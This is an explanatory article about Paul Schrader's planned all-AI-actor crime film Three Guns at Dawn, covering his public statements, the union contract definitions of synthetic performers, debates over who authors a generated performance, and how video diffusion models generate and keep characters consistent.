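# Paul Schrader's plan for a film with only AI actors

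## What Schrader said and the film he plans

*Three Guns at Dawn* is a crime film that the American screenwriter and director Paul Schrader wants to make with AI actors, human-looking characters whose appearance and performance are computer-generated. The story follows three brothers who hate one another and spend the film trying to kill each other. Schrader wrote it for human actors in 2023 but could not cast it. In September 2026, during the Venice film festival, he told reporters he would make it with AI instead.

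Schrader had turned 80 that July. He wrote *Taxi Driver* (1976), *Raging Bull* and *The Last Temptation of Christ* for the director Martin Scorsese. He has also directed films since *Blue Collar* in 1978, including *American Gigolo*, *Mishima*, *Affliction* and *First Reformed*, in which a priest has a crisis of conscience over the ruin of the environment. He often writes about a solitary man with a job and something to atone for. He calls these characters "men in a room", according to AnOther's *Paul Schrader on Master Gardener*, a 2023 interview that also describes his struggle to finance many of his projects in the 1990s and 2000s. His recent films are small and quickly made. He shot *Oh, Canada* in 17 days, The Film Stage reported in December 2023. Because he has been short of money for much of his career, he has an obvious interest in performers who cost nothing, which may influence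 what he says about AI.

### The statements of September 2026

Schrader had come to Venice with *The Basics of Philosophy*, a conventionally cast film about a teacher at a small Midwestern college who is writing a book on Spinoza. La Biennale di Venezia's festival page for the film lists Jack Huston, Sofia Boutella and Bill Pullman in the cast, and credits a cinematographer, costume designer, makeup artist and the other usual crew. But his interviews around the premiere soon turned to his next project.

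The Hollywood Reporter first reported the news. The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader says he's ready to make an all-AI-"actor" movie*, published on 4 September, quotes Schrader's description of a noir "built around AI-generated human prototypes rather than name actors." He called the project "reconfigured" and said that its previous producer, *Training Day* director Antoine Fuqua, was no longer involved. Asked about work, he said, "Those jobs are gone, babe," and added that people could scream "Stop AI" as much as they liked and still not stop it.

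"Human prototypes" is Schrader's own phrase and has no settled meaning in the film trade. Read strictly, "rather than name actors" rules out only stars, so unknown performers could still supply a voice or a way of walking for a generated face. The press took him to mean no human performers at all, as in The Playlist's headline the same day, *Paul Schrader Reveals ‘Three Guns At Dawn’ Will Be Made Entirely With AI* (2026). The A.V. Club was a little more careful about the film's title, which it inferred from "context clues" in Schrader's comments about the plot.

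On 6 September, The Playlist published an interview, *Paul Schrader Says He Turned To AI* (2026), in which Schrader said he made the change because Black actors had rejected a story with no good Black characters in it. The project "sort of died", he said, until AI came along. Several outlets covered the rest of the interview, including The A.V. Club in a hostile piece, *Paul Schrader just going to let AI do his racist movie for him*. It quotes him saying "We're making them!" about the performers, and conceding that people are upset and that he can understand why. He also said, "Musicians are getting hit first. Then actors." According to the same piece, AI would generate the whole film, not only the people in it.

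The remark about Black actors caused a row, and within days Schrader wrote to the magazine MovieMaker to amend it. Giacomazzo (2026) reported on 10 September, in *‘Taxi Driver’ Writer Paul Schrader Says AI Means He ‘Didn’t Need Black Actors’*, that Schrader now said he and Fuqua could have found Black performers, but not three "bankable" ones, meaning actors whose names persuade investors to pay for a film. He had then rewritten the brothers as white men and met the same obstacle. "AI actors need not be bankable," he wrote. He added that he was making an AI film mainly because he was "fascinated by the technological possibilities", not because of the story.

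In under a week, Schrader had attributed the decision to actors' refusals, financing and curiosity. All three explanations can be true, but they would lead him to act differently. If he only wanted this story on screen, he would presumably go back to human actors once three stars said yes, but not if he wants to find out what the technology can do. In that case, he might be content with a film that nobody else would call a success.

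### A script from 2023

In April 2023 World of Reel reported, citing a New York Magazine interview, that Schrader had a screenplay called *Three Guns at Dawn* and was trying to get Fuqua to direct it. At about the same time, Schrader told AnOther that he was writing a script about three Black brothers in South Central Los Angeles, all around 30 and "all very buff", and that he would not direct it. He was delighted with the premise, and said the greatest moment a writer has is finding an idea so good that it "wants to go out and announce itself".

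Most later accounts say that Schrader wrote the script during the 2023 Hollywood strikes, a claim that comes from Schrader himself. The Playlist's *‘Three Guns At Dawn’* quotes him telling the French newspaper Le Monde in December 2023, "I wrote it during the strike". But the writers' strike began that May, some weeks after he had started pitching the script to Fuqua. He probably had the story and some kind of draft by April and finished it during the strikes, which would also explain why he described the script to AnOther as still in progress.

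By the end of the year, Fuqua had become the producer. Schrader said that Fuqua had sold the script to Netflix and now wanted him to direct. World of Reel (2023) reported on 29 December that Schrader was hesitating because he worried about accusations of cultural appropriation, and that he had thought of sharing the job with a Black co-director. It urged him to just direct the film.

He did not direct it, and little is documented about the next two and a half years. By Schrader's account in September 2026, the script went out to actors, no bankable cast came together for either the Black or the white version, and Fuqua left. It is unclear what became of the Netflix sale. This matters because a company that buys a screenplay ordinarily buys the right to film it, so Schrader would need either Netflix's consent or the rights back. He mentioned neither in the September remarks the press quoted.

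Reports also disagree about one of the three main characters. In 2023, AnOther and Le Monde both described the third brother as a serial killer, and Schrader still did when he spoke to The Hollywood Reporter in early September 2026. A couple of days later he told The Playlist that the character was "a sexual criminal", a description the Chicago Defender repeated, and by 10 September Giacomazzo was calling the character "a serial sex offender". Schrader himself described the character as a killer and as a sexual criminal in the same week, so careless reporting does not explain the difference. The character may be both, a rewrite may have changed him, or Schrader may describe his plot a little differently each time. Accounts of the other two brothers vary less. One is a corrupt policeman, and the other is a drug dealer, a trafficker or a drug lord, depending on the interview.

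Schrader's statements leave it unclear whether the brothers will appear Black or white on screen. He told The Playlist that with AI he "didn't need Black actors", which suggests generated Black characters. But he told MovieMaker that he had already turned the brothers into white men.

### The other films

In The A.V. Club's account of Schrader's Hollywood Reporter interview, *Three Guns at Dawn* is the third of three planned projects. The first, *Non Compos Mentis*, seems to have a human cast. The second, *The Doors of Perception*, will include about 15 minutes of AI-generated imagery to convey the visions brought on by ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew from the Amazon. If Schrader films the rest of it conventionally, it will be a hybrid of photographed actors and generated images. That is a much more modest use of AI than generating every performer, and drug visions are a forgiving place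 to start because viewers don't expect them to look real.

Schrader gave a different count in his letter to MovieMaker. He said he had three projects without AI, the first due to begin production in October 2026, in addition to *Three Guns at Dawn*. That makes four films, only one of which uses AI, whereas the count he gave in Venice was three films, two of which use AI. The counts would agree if Schrader considers *The Doors of Perception* a non-AI film because people play the parts, and if he left another film out in Venice, but this explanation is a guess. On either count he plans to keep working with human actors, and in the letter he presented the AI film as an experiment alongside his ordinary work.

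### What Schrader has said about AI since 2023

Schrader was interested in the technology at least three years before the announcement. *A Conversation With Paul Schrader* (RealClearBooks, May 2023) describes him typing "bald", "sick" and "Richard Gere" into his phone and showing the interviewer the generated picture, at which both men burst out laughing. Schrader was about to film *Oh, Canada*, with Gere as a dying filmmaker, so the picture may also have been useful to him as a quick sketch. He had reservations about AI, however, and told AnOther that same year that it was one of four new horsemen of the apocalypse, along with global collapse, nuclear holocaust and rampant viruses.

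In January 2025 Schrader wrote on Facebook that he had asked ChatGPT for an idea for a Paul Schrader film, and then for ideas in the style of twelve other directors, from Ingmar Bergman and F. W. Murnau to Quentin Tarantino. The post, which World of Reel (2025) reproduced, began "I'M STUNNED." He thought every idea was good and original, and each had taken seconds, so he asked why a writer should spend months looking for one. Movieguide's *This Director Advocates for AI in Hollywood* quotes at length a reply in the comments from Christian Becker, a television producer. Becker argued that ChatGPT could imitate a Schrader or a Tarantino only because they had already put their work out, and that writers who relied on it would never find a voice of their own for others to imitate.

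Becker's point is about where new styles come from, and it does not refute Schrader's observation. A producer who needs a usable premise on a deadline does not care whether it brings anything new to the art. But a premise is also the easiest part of a film to produce. Schrader was the only judge of these ideas, he knew where they came from, and no one has watched a film made from any of them.

By October 2025 Schrader had moved from ideas to whole films, telling Vanity Fair that the first AI feature was about two years away and that he had just been on the phone about a script of his that would be "perfect" to do entirely with AI. Ganz adds, in *'Taxi Driver' scribe Paul Schrader has 'perfect script' for AI feature film*, that he called the technology "just a tool". In My Central Oregon's *Paul Schrader says he has ‘a perfect script’ for an AI-generated film*, he supported this by arguing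 that a novelist conveys a character's reaction through a code of words, while a filmmaker with the right software can shape the reaction directly on the face. This is a writer's view of acting, and an actor would object that on a normal film the performer brings the reaction, often to the director's surprise. Schrader's own practice supports that objection. According to AnOther, Quintessa Swindell, who played a lead in *Master Gardener*, told him that the character needed an outburst he had not written, and he wrote the scene.

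Schrader did not say which script was perfect for AI, though it may have been *Three Guns at Dawn*. The remark shows that he was already matching a script to the technology eleven months before September 2026, when he said a failed casting search had driven him to it. Of the reasons he gave that month, curiosity has been documented the longest.

Schrader gave the fullest statement of his views in late May 2026, in his keynote at AI on the Lot, an annual conference on AI and entertainment that drew more than 2,400 people to Culver City, California. Westfield's *Filmmaker Paul Schrader lets loose in zesty keynote at AI conference* (2026) reports the speech in detail. Other writers and artists had attacked him for agreeing to appear ("It was as if I shot the family dog," he said), and he spent much of the speech on a new experiment. He had asked ChatGPT for a screenplay idea in his own style,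 and it produced a treatment, a prose outline of a film, titled "The Collection Agency". Its hero is a typical Schrader protagonist, a lonely debt collector and former campaigner against pornography who becomes obsessed with a younger webcam performer and whose moral life falls apart. Geo News (2026) adds that the character is a Catholic with a secret and that the debts he collects are medical.

Schrader said that he usually needs four to six months to develop an idea to that point, testing it and throwing most of it away. He said that if he sent the treatment out, people would call it "second-rate Schrader" and be right, but that it would soon be first-rate, and was already first-rate *NCIS* (a long-running American police series). He told the audience that ChatGPT had read everything he had ever written "in a matter of a minute", but a language model normally produces text from patterns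 it learned earlier, in training on an enormous body of writing. For Schrader, that could include scripts and fifty years of reviews, interviews and plot summaries. Some versions can also search the web while they answer. A close imitation is therefore good evidence that Schrader has a distinct and heavily documented style, but weaker evidence of what the same software would do for a writer without one.

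Schrader conceded that "AI does not create — it combines," and that it has to get an idea from where the idea already exists. But he also said one could describe artists in the same way.

In the rest of the keynote, Schrader wondered aloud why studios still pay extras and said that the real breakthrough would be a profitable film with a wholly artificial lead. Albert Cheng, the head of AI at Amazon MGM Studios, was sceptical of that, and Schrader said Cheng was "just afraid". Schrader also described an AI-assisted project he was already working on, in which he could change scenes, shots and even the actors' looks almost at once. "You didn't have to call the actors back," he said. Geo News reports that he is reworking an old script with generative tools, which may be the same project. If that script was *Three Guns at Dawn*, work on it began months before Venice. But his remark about the actors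 implies that the project used human actors, so it sounds more like a hybrid than like the film he announced in September.

Schrader was cheerful about his own prospects. He said he would ride into the sunset on "the broken horse called movies", while younger filmmakers would have to find another way. BFI's *The Gospel of Paul Schrader* quotes a version of this line from 2006, when he was 60 and thought he had perhaps ten years of films left.

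Schrader was less cheerful by the autumn. On 21 November 2026 The Guardian published an interview in which he described a longer session with an AI system, which Singh (2026) retells in *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver, Asked AI to Write Like Him*. Schrader asked for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. He judged half of them good and put three on a level with his own ideas. He chose one, and the system divided it into three acts and then into more than 40 scenes. Singh observes that up to this point Schrader was exercising taste, as a writer does when somebody pitches him a story. Then he asked for the opening scene, and the system described a house at night with a BMW outside and a break in the clouds that determined exactly how the light fell on the car.

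"I got scared. I walked away from the table," he said. In Singh's reading, the stage direction scared him because it was so concise. It gave a director and a cinematographer enough to picture the same shot, and it ended about where Schrader would have ended it. A Greek report from the same day, LiFO's *Ο Πολ Σρέιντερ ετοιμάζει νέα ταινία με AI* (2026), took its headline from another of his remarks, about opening a monster's cage. In May he had already told the conference that artists were barely keeping a step ahead of the monster.

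Between January 2025 and November 2026, Schrader was impressed first by a premise, then by a treatment, and then by the wording of a single direction, each closer to the part of the craft he would have considered his own. Better models may partly explain this progression, as may the differences in what he requested. The test was not controlled, and by his own count half of the ten ideas were not good. He was also again judging an imitation of himself, though few people are better placed to say whether a line reads like his writing.

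All of these experiments concern writing, but *Three Guns at Dawn* already has a script written by a human. It lacks three performances. Nothing Schrader has described publicly shows a generated character holding an audience's attention through a scene, let alone a feature, and a good stage direction about a parked car is little evidence that software can generate a performance worth watching.

### The state of the project in December 2026

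Schrader still had the plan in late November, when LiFO described him as preparing a new film with AI. His public appearances that autumn were for older work. In October, Lindsay (2026) reported in *Paul Schrader to Receive Ojai Film Festival’s Inaugural Storyteller Award* that the Californian festival would honour him, give *The Basics of Philosophy* its West Coast premiere and show *Taxi Driver* for its fiftieth anniversary.

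By early December nobody had announced a budget, investor or distributor for *Three Guns at Dawn*, or a producer to replace Fuqua. Schrader had not named the AI model that would generate the video from text, pictures or other footage, or a company to operate it. It was unclear whether human performers would voice the characters or have their movements recorded to animate them. The film had no start or release date, and it could easily be years away because two or three other films were ahead of it. Schrader has a finished script and says he intends to make the film, but the same script has already failed to get made once, despite a well-known producer and a sale to Netflix.

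Even so, the things Schrader said about the film reach well beyond it. They come down to six claims, any of which could be right while the others are wrong:

1. A director can now make a feature film in which AI actors play all the parts.
2. Such a film can do without stars, because AI actors "need not be bankable".
3. AI actors can take roles that human actors have refused.
4. Audiences will care about generated characters, and pay to see them again.
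5. The jobs that AI actors threaten are already gone.
6. Nobody can stop it.

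## What an AI actor is

Whether AI actors can play every part in a film depends on what counts as an AI actor. In everyday use, the phrase could cover both a face that software generated from a line of text and one that copies a hired actor's every blink. The most careful definition comes from a labour contract, because the definition there determines when a film company has obligations to a union.

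The union is SAG-AFTRA, which represents US screen actors, broadcasters and recording artists. Its term is "synthetic performer". SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), the film and television agreement that followed that year's strike, defines this as a "digitally-created asset" that meets four conditions:

1. Its makers intend it to give, and it does give, the clear impression of a human performer whom viewers would not recognise as any identifiable real one.
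2. No human being voices it.
3. It is not a digital replica, meaning a computer-made copy of a real performer's voice or likeness.
4. The producer has no employment arrangement for the film with a human performer in that role.

The clause applies only to characters made with generative AI, which the contract describes as AI that learns patterns from data and produces content based on them. It does not cover the computer-generated imagery and visual effects that studios were already using.

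### The conditions in detail

The wording about impressions requires both an intention to create the impression and success in creating it. A cartoon rabbit is not covered because nobody intends it to pass for a real actor. A producer whose generated lead was meant to look human but looked plainly fake could also argue that the clause did not apply. The text leaves open whether a character still qualifies when viewers already know it is generated. After the headlines of September 2026, few people will watch *Three Guns at Dawn* believing that the brothers are real actors. The sensible reading is that the condition concerns how a character looks and behaves on screen, since otherwise a producer could avoid it by disclosing the use of AI on the poster.

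SAG-AFTRA's bulletin for members, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Synthetic Performer vs Digital Replica* (2024), states that a character with a live performer's voice is not a synthetic performer. A company could therefore generate a character's face, body and every gesture, hire someone to read the lines, and the character would fall outside the definition. The negotiators may have accepted this because the voice actor would at least have a job on the film, even though software would perform the physical part of the role. The definition also does not address cases where a person speaks the lines and software turns the speech into a different voice.

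The next condition covers two kinds of digital replica. An "employment-based" replica copies a performer the producer has hired for the film and shows them in material they did not perform. An "independently created" replica shows a recognisable real performer playing a character in a film the producer has not hired them for. In 2023, a replica counted as employment-based only if the performer physically took part in making it, typically in a scanning session. Under the 2026 agreement, a replica the producer builds from the film's own footage, without a scan, also counts.

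The employment condition concerns hiring, not technique. It applies separately to each role in each film, so the same generated character could be a synthetic performer in one production and not in the next.

Union members ratified the 2026 agreement with 91.4% in favour, Screen Daily reported. The agreement runs until June 2030 and barely changes the definition. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) repeats the conditions on human appearance, voice and hiring. It does not list the exclusion of replicas separately, presumably because a character that resembles no particular person cannot be a replica of one. The most visible change is the name, which has gone from "synthetic performer" to "Synthetic". The summary gives no reason for this, but the union had probably never liked the word "performer", since its 2024 bulletin offered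 "synthetic fake" as an alternative.

The new agreement also requires producers to show that a synthetic adds "significant additional value", even compared with a digital replica, and allows digital replication to count as human performance for this purpose. That sounds strange, since a replica is used to portray people in scenes they never played. The union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, explained in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* that he sees "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". The main difference is that a replica is based on a union member, whom the producer has to pay and whose consent the producer needs. That distinction makes sense for a union, but it doesn't help much in deciding who did the acting.

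New York defines synthetic performers differently in a law that requires advertisers to disclose them. The law has been in force since 9 June 2026, according to Neumann's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law* (2026). The definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) also requires a human-seeming performer whom nobody could identify, but it has no condition about voice or employment. The advertiser only has to intend the impression of a human performer, whether or not it succeeds. The definition covers assets made with "a software algorithm" as well as generative AI, which appears to include older computer graphics. A generated face with a hired actor's voice therefore counts as a synthetic performer in a New York advertisement but not in a union film. The law exempts film advertisements that use the synthetic performer consistently with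 the film itself, so a trailer for *Three Guns at Dawn* would need no label.

### Near neighbours

Several older or less extreme techniques also show something other than unaltered footage of an actor, and they differ in what a human contributes.

| Kind | Face | Voice | Movement and expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performer | Generated, and nobody's in particular | Generated | Generated, or at any rate not from anyone hired for the role |
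| Digital replica | A copy of a real performer's | Copied, generated or another actor's | Generated or another actor's |
| Performance capture | A digital character's | Usually the captured actor's | The captured actor's |
| Animated character with a human voice | Drawn or modelled | A hired actor's | The animators' work |
| Filmed actor altered by AI | The actor's own, perhaps retouched | The actor's own, perhaps adjusted | The actor's own |

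*The Brutalist* is a well-known example of alteration. Adrien Brody and Felicity Jones speak Hungarian in some scenes, and the film's editor, Dávid Jancsó, revealed that the production had enhanced their voices with software from Respeecher, using his own Hungarian speech. Duke University notes that the film still won three Academy Awards, including Best Actor. The voters evidently still considered the performance Brody's. The AI-assisted project that Schrader described in his May keynote seems to belong in this group too.

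### Five cases

Tilly Norwood is the character most people have in mind when they talk about AI actors. Particle6, a London company run by the actor and producer Eline Van der Velden, presented it as an actress at an industry event in Zurich in September 2025, and human actors responded angrily. TheWrap uses the character as its standard example of a synthetic. The face looks human and belongs to no identifiable performer, so the label fits as long as the voice is also generated and nobody has been hired to play the part. If a producer cast Tilly Norwood in a film and paid a woman to speak the lines, the character would not be a synthetic performer in that film, even if the publicity called it an AI actress.

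Recreations of dead actors are easier to define. Viewers are meant to recognise the actor, so a recreation is a digital replica whether or not the estate has given permission. It is employment-based if the actor had been hired for the film before dying, and otherwise independently created. The acting is harder to classify. When *Rogue One* (2016) brought back Peter Cushing, who had died in 1994, Guy Henry played the scenes and the effects team gave him Cushing's face. Under the 2023 terms that would be a replica of Cushing, even though Henry performed the movements.

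Gollum, the creature in Peter Jackson's *The Lord of the Rings* films, meets almost none of the conditions. He does not look like a human performer, and Andy Serkis, whom the production hired for the role, supplied his voice and movements. A Gollum generated without Serkis would probably fall outside the clause as well, because the contract exempts the non-human characters that studios have customarily made without performers. The clause therefore gives less protection to actors who specialise in non-human roles than to those who play humans.

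If a company instead hires an actor and uses his recorded movements and expressions to drive a generated human face that resembles no real person, the result could be indistinguishable on screen from a synthetic performer. Under the contract it isn't one, even with a generated voice, because somebody has been employed in the role. It is unclear how much the actor must do. An actor who plays every scene counts, but one who spends an afternoon supplying a few walks and shrugs for three characters may not. If the movements came from a library that performers recorded years earlier for other purposes, the character would be synthetic, because nobody would have been hired for this film.

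Read literally, the 2023 contract treats a generated face that happens to look like a living actor as neither an independently created replica nor a synthetic performer. It is not a replica, because that requires an intention to evoke the real person, and it is hard to call it a synthetic performer, because viewers recognise someone. The contract does require consent for deliberate borrowing on a smaller scale, as when a producer types an actor's name and a facial feature into the generator and gets that actor's recognisable mouth. An actor who finds their own likeness in somebody else's film would have to show that its makers intended the resemblance, and the best evidence would be the instructions they typed.

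These interpretations have had little testing. While members were voting on the 2026 agreement, two studio sources told TheWrap that synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios.

### Who gives the performance

Schrader attributes an AI actor's performance to the filmmaker and calls AI "just a tool". He compares the filmmaker to a novelist, who creates a character's reaction through a code of words. The A.V. Club's *Paul Schrader claims to have the "perfect script" for an AI-generated feature* quotes him as adding, "An actor has their own code." He says the filmmaker is now a "pixelator", who can sculpt the emotion on a face as an author sculpts a reaction in a story.

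The comparison with novels is weaker than it sounds, because a novelist who writes that a man winced leaves the reader to imagine the wince, while a film has to show exactly how his mouth and eyes move. If Schrader types that the corrupt policeman winces and a model generates the face, he has described the wince as a novelist would, and the model has determined how it looks. "Sculpt" better describes adjusting the result afterwards, such as by delaying a blink or tightening the jaw until it is right.

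Character animators have shaped faces from outside for about a century, and their work is the best evidence for Schrader's view. Audiences cry over drawn animals whose bodies no actor ever played, so this method can produce a moving performance, and there is no reason in principle why software should prevent it. But in animation, the animators, often many of them, choose the expressions, and the director approves or rejects their work. If a hired operator does the detailed shaping on *Three Guns at Dawn*, a good part of the performance will be that operator's. If nobody does, and Schrader picks the best of the model's output, it is hard to say that he sculpted the performance.

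Schrader's remark about the actor's code seems to imply more than he intends. If actors have a code of their own, then the actor and the director are both authors of a reaction in an ordinary film, and the software replaces the actor. That is a bigger change than a new camera. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, the producer Cary Woods (2026) defends AI as "another tool in the creative process". He points out that sound, digital cameras and computer graphics did not remove the need for creative vision, and cites Steven Soderbergh's documentary about John Lennon, which puts AI-generated video beside archival material. All of that can be true, and the director can remain the author of the film, but Woods misses that the director has not given the performances in it.

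Some filmmakers who use AI make this distinction themselves. The director Eliza McNitt still works with a crew, and told a conference in October 2026 that the tools let her communicate with them "so much more clearly". The headline of the report, Loving's (2026) *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*, also includes the remark "We Should Unplug Tilly Norwood".

The ability to surprise a director does not by itself separate human actors from software. Actors would say that they contribute choices the director had not thought of, as Quintessa Swindell did with the outburst in *Master Gardener*. But generated footage is also full of things nobody asked for, and a director can choose among fifty generated winces as he would among fifty takes. A language model might even have proposed Swindell's outburst, since ChatGPT readily supplied Schrader with plots.

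The phrase "just a tool" is harder to defend if the model surprises Schrader, because some of what moves the audience then did not start with him. If it never surprises him, the three brothers can only be as interesting as what he could already picture, and he would lose what Swindell gave him. He could answer that painters and photographers have always kept happy accidents, and that keeping one is an artistic choice. This is a fair answer for occasional accidents, but it becomes less convincing as they make up more of the performance, and they could make up most of a feature-length role made from typed descriptions.

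Another objection is that the real actors may be the people in the training footage, since a model that learned from filmed human beings produces faces based on patterns in their performances. The union and the studios took this possibility seriously enough in 2023 to agree to meet regularly about what payment, "if any", was due for footage used to train systems that create synthetic performers. Westfield reports that Schrader said in the keynote that AI combines and does not create, and then added, "But you still have to come up with something." This is awkward for him when applied to acting, because if the software only combines, that "something" has to come from Schrader, an operator or the actors in the training footage.

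But human actors learn from other actors too. Many young men have copied Marlon Brando without crediting him. Earlier performers don't become authors of a new work by influencing it, unless the copy is close enough for viewers to recognise, and the contract already calls such a copy a replica. The training objection is therefore stronger as an argument about payment than about authorship. Actors can reasonably resent a machine that learned from their work and competes with them for roles, even if none of the expressions it generates is theirs.

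Who authored a generated performance depends on who made the choices and in how much detail. It could be Schrader, if he closely directs each look and pause, or a team of operators he barely mentions. If he accepts whatever the system generates, the performance could have no author in any strong sense. Schrader sometimes talks as though the AI, rather than he, were the performer. He calls ChatGPT "Alex Indigo", and in the same keynote he imagined a generated star as an actor who "works for nothing". He was partly joking, but people don't usually talk about a tool that way.

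### Where *Three Guns at Dawn* belongs

Schrader's announcement most naturally reads as a plan for three synthetic performers. In his earlier keynote, according to Geo News, he looked forward to "an AI protagonist, not a hybrid". He has not given the details that would confirm this reading, and they could differ for each brother.

The voices matter most, because if a person speaks a brother's lines, that brother is not a synthetic performer under the union's definition, even if his whole image is generated. If software makes the voice, he still counts as one, unless the voice recognisably copies a real performer's, which would make him a replica. Movement is the next most important factor. If Schrader hires someone to act out the scenes and puts a generated face over the result, the character will be closer to Gollum than to Tilly Norwood, because a human being will have given at least the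 physical performance. Schrader might also play the scenes himself on camera as a guide for the software. The contract does not specify whether that would make him a performer employed in the role, but he would then have a much better claim to have given the performance.

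## How a feature film with AI actors is made

Schrader's first claim is that a director can now make a feature in which AI actors play all the parts. The director would use a video generation model, an AI system that produces moving images, often with sound, from text, pictures or other video. In May 2026 these models typically produced clips of 15 to 30 seconds, according to The Philippine Herald's *Trailer Launched For History-Making AI Feature Film, Hell Grind*, which reports figures from the company behind one such feature. A filmmaker therefore has to assemble a feature from hundreds of clips and keep each character's looks, voice and behavior consistent across them.

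### From noise to a clip

Most video generation models work by diffusion. To train one, engineers take a huge collection of clips with written descriptions and add random noise to them, in amounts ranging from a light speckle to complete static. A neural network estimates which part of each noisy clip is noise, and the training software adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference between its estimate and the actual noise. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can produce a plausible clip from pure static.

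To generate a new clip, the software fills a block of frames with random numbers. The network estimates the noise, the software removes some of it, and they repeat this, often dozens of times. The first rounds set the broad layout, such as where a man is standing and where the window is. Later rounds add details such as his stubble and the creases in his jacket. In the standard design, the software generates all the frames together, which helps keep the movement smooth. Different starting noise produces a different clip from the same description, so a director can ask for ten takes of one shot.

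The description steers every round. A separate network converts the words into numbers, and the video network uses them each time it estimates the noise. Many systems also exaggerate the influence of the text. They make one estimate with the description, *e₁*, and one without it, *e₀*, and then use

*e₀* + *w*(*e₁* − *e₀*)

where *w* is a number greater than 1. A higher *w* makes the clip follow the description more closely, but if it is too high the picture becomes harsh and oversaturated. Something similar probably happens to acting. A strong push towards "angry" favours whatever most distinguishes angry clips from other clips, which is more likely to be bared teeth than a man putting down his glass a little too slowly.

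The user can also supply a reference image of a character, which the software converts into numbers and feeds to the network alongside the text. Or the user can supply the first frame of the clip, and sometimes the last, and the model generates the movement. This gives the user much tighter control over how the character looks at the start, but not over what the face does two seconds later.

### Why the clips are short

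The network treats a clip as many small blocks, each covering a patch of the picture for a fraction of a second. In the standard design it compares every block with every other, which helps keep a face consistent from the beginning of the clip to the end. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the clip's length, so a 20-second clip needs four times as many as a 10-second one. A 95-minute film is 570 times as long as a 10-second clip and would need about 325,000 times as many comparisons. The blocks also have to fit in the computer chips' memory.

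Amit Jain, the chief executive of the video company Luma AI, doesn't think short clips are much of a handicap. Luma's clips lasted about 10 seconds at most when Rottenberg (2025) interviewed him in the summer of 2025 for *If Anyone Can Make A Movie Now*, and Jain replied that the average shot in a film is only eight seconds long. Ten seconds is enough for an average shot, but some takes are much longer, and the shots in a scene have to match. When a film cuts from one brother to another across a table, the audience sees one room at one moment, but the software may have generated the two shots separately, carrying over only what the filmmaker supplied.

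The simplest way to make a longer shot is to use the last frames of one clip as the first frames of the next, but small errors then accumulate. If a character's jaw is slightly too wide at the end of one clip, the next may widen it further, and after several extensions he can look like a different person. Researchers try to limit this drift by keeping a compressed record of earlier frames, by returning to the original reference pictures at each extension, and by training models on their own flawed output so that they correct errors instead of adding to them. Some newer systems generate several shots at once, so that the model compares frames across cuts. All of these methods keep a character consistent for longer, but none can generate a 95-minute film in one pass.

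### Designing a character and keeping it the same

A production usually begins with still pictures, because they are cheap to make and easy to compare. Ash Koosha, who directed the AI feature *Dreams of Violets*, created his characters by typing descriptions of real Iranians he knew, according to Prof G Media. He used Google's image models to make the core frames and Kling AI, a Chinese video model, to animate them. For *Three Guns at Dawn*, someone would have to generate many candidates for each brother and choose one, in place of casting an actor.

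The production then needs pictures of the chosen man in profile, laughing, in bad light, and in the suit he wears on the second day of the story. These become the reference set for every later shot. If they are not enough, technicians can train the model further on them. A common method leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on file that shifts its output towards the character. Because the man doesn't exist, the training pictures are themselves generated, and any inconsistencies between them carry over into the add-on. Too much of this training also makes a character stiff, because the model reproduces the expressions and lighting of the pictures along with the face.

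Researchers often measure character consistency with face recognition software, which converts each face into a list of numbers and calculates how close the lists are. This detects a changed nose, but it is a poor measure of whether a character walks, speaks or loses his temper the same way he did ten minutes earlier. A face that never moved would score very well, but a director needs one that changes constantly and still looks like the same person, which is harder to achieve and to measure.

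When two characters share a shot, a model can mix up their features, giving one man's hair or jaw to the other. The three brothers in Schrader's story add a difficulty, because they should look somewhat alike without the model mixing up their features.

### Generating the shots

Making a film with AI actors can take a lot of preparation. Koosha said in Rotten Tomatoes' *Dreams of Violets Creators on How Their AI-Generated Film Was Made* that he wrote a screenplay and planned the staging of each sequence before using the AI, as he would for a traditional film. Landes reports in *Cannes Film Cost $500,000 to Make* that the makers of *Hell Grind*, a 95-minute fantasy about four street thieves on the road to hell, wrote 3,000-word prompts for each scene. A page of screenplay has perhaps 200 words, so the instructions for a scene can be several times as long as the scene. The prompts have to specify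 much of what an actor, a costume designer and a camera operator would decide without being told.

A character's voice can come from three sources. Some models generate speech together with the picture. In other productions, a human actor records the lines and software moves the character's lips to match. Koosha voiced every character himself, then used AI to change the recordings to suit each character's age and sex. Recording the voice first sets the timing of a line, including the hesitations, before anyone generates the face, but it does not guarantee a good match. TheWrap's review of *Dreams of Violets* called the dialogue muddy and disconnected from the images.

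Facial expressions are the hardest thing to direct, because the same prompt produces a different one each time. Koosha, who has good reason to praise the technology, called it a fallacy that a filmmaker can get a good shot just by talking to the model, and said that composition and motion still had "a long way to go".

More precise methods use a human performance or drawing as a guide. In 2025 Jain showed Rottenberg a clip of an employee lumbering down an office hallway like a monkey, then a version in which the software had turned him into a monkey with the same movements. An actor could play a brother in the same way, and the character would copy every blink. Connie He, a former Pixar storyboard artist, had her team fully animate the frames of her short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, then used a Google model to render them in a style she had trained it on. According to TheWrap's *Hollywood's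 AI Appetite Has Sped Up*, she thinks this probably cost more than animating the film in the usual way. Both methods give the director control, but they require much of the labour that an AI actor is supposed to save.

### Choosing, cutting and repairing

If the director can't specify an expression, he can keep generating clips until he gets a good one. The first 25 minutes of *Hell Grind* took 16,181 generated clips to fill 253 shots, or about 64 per shot. This is the best production measurement available, although it comes from Higgsfield, whose platform the film advertises. The team may have passed over many usable clips in favour of better ones, so the ratio doesn't measure how often generation failed.

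Generating more takes also has diminishing returns. If the quality of the takes follows a bell curve, the best of ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 64 about 2.3. The director would pay more than six times as much for an improvement about 50% larger. More takes won't help at all if the model can't produce the slight, unexpected reaction that a scene needs.

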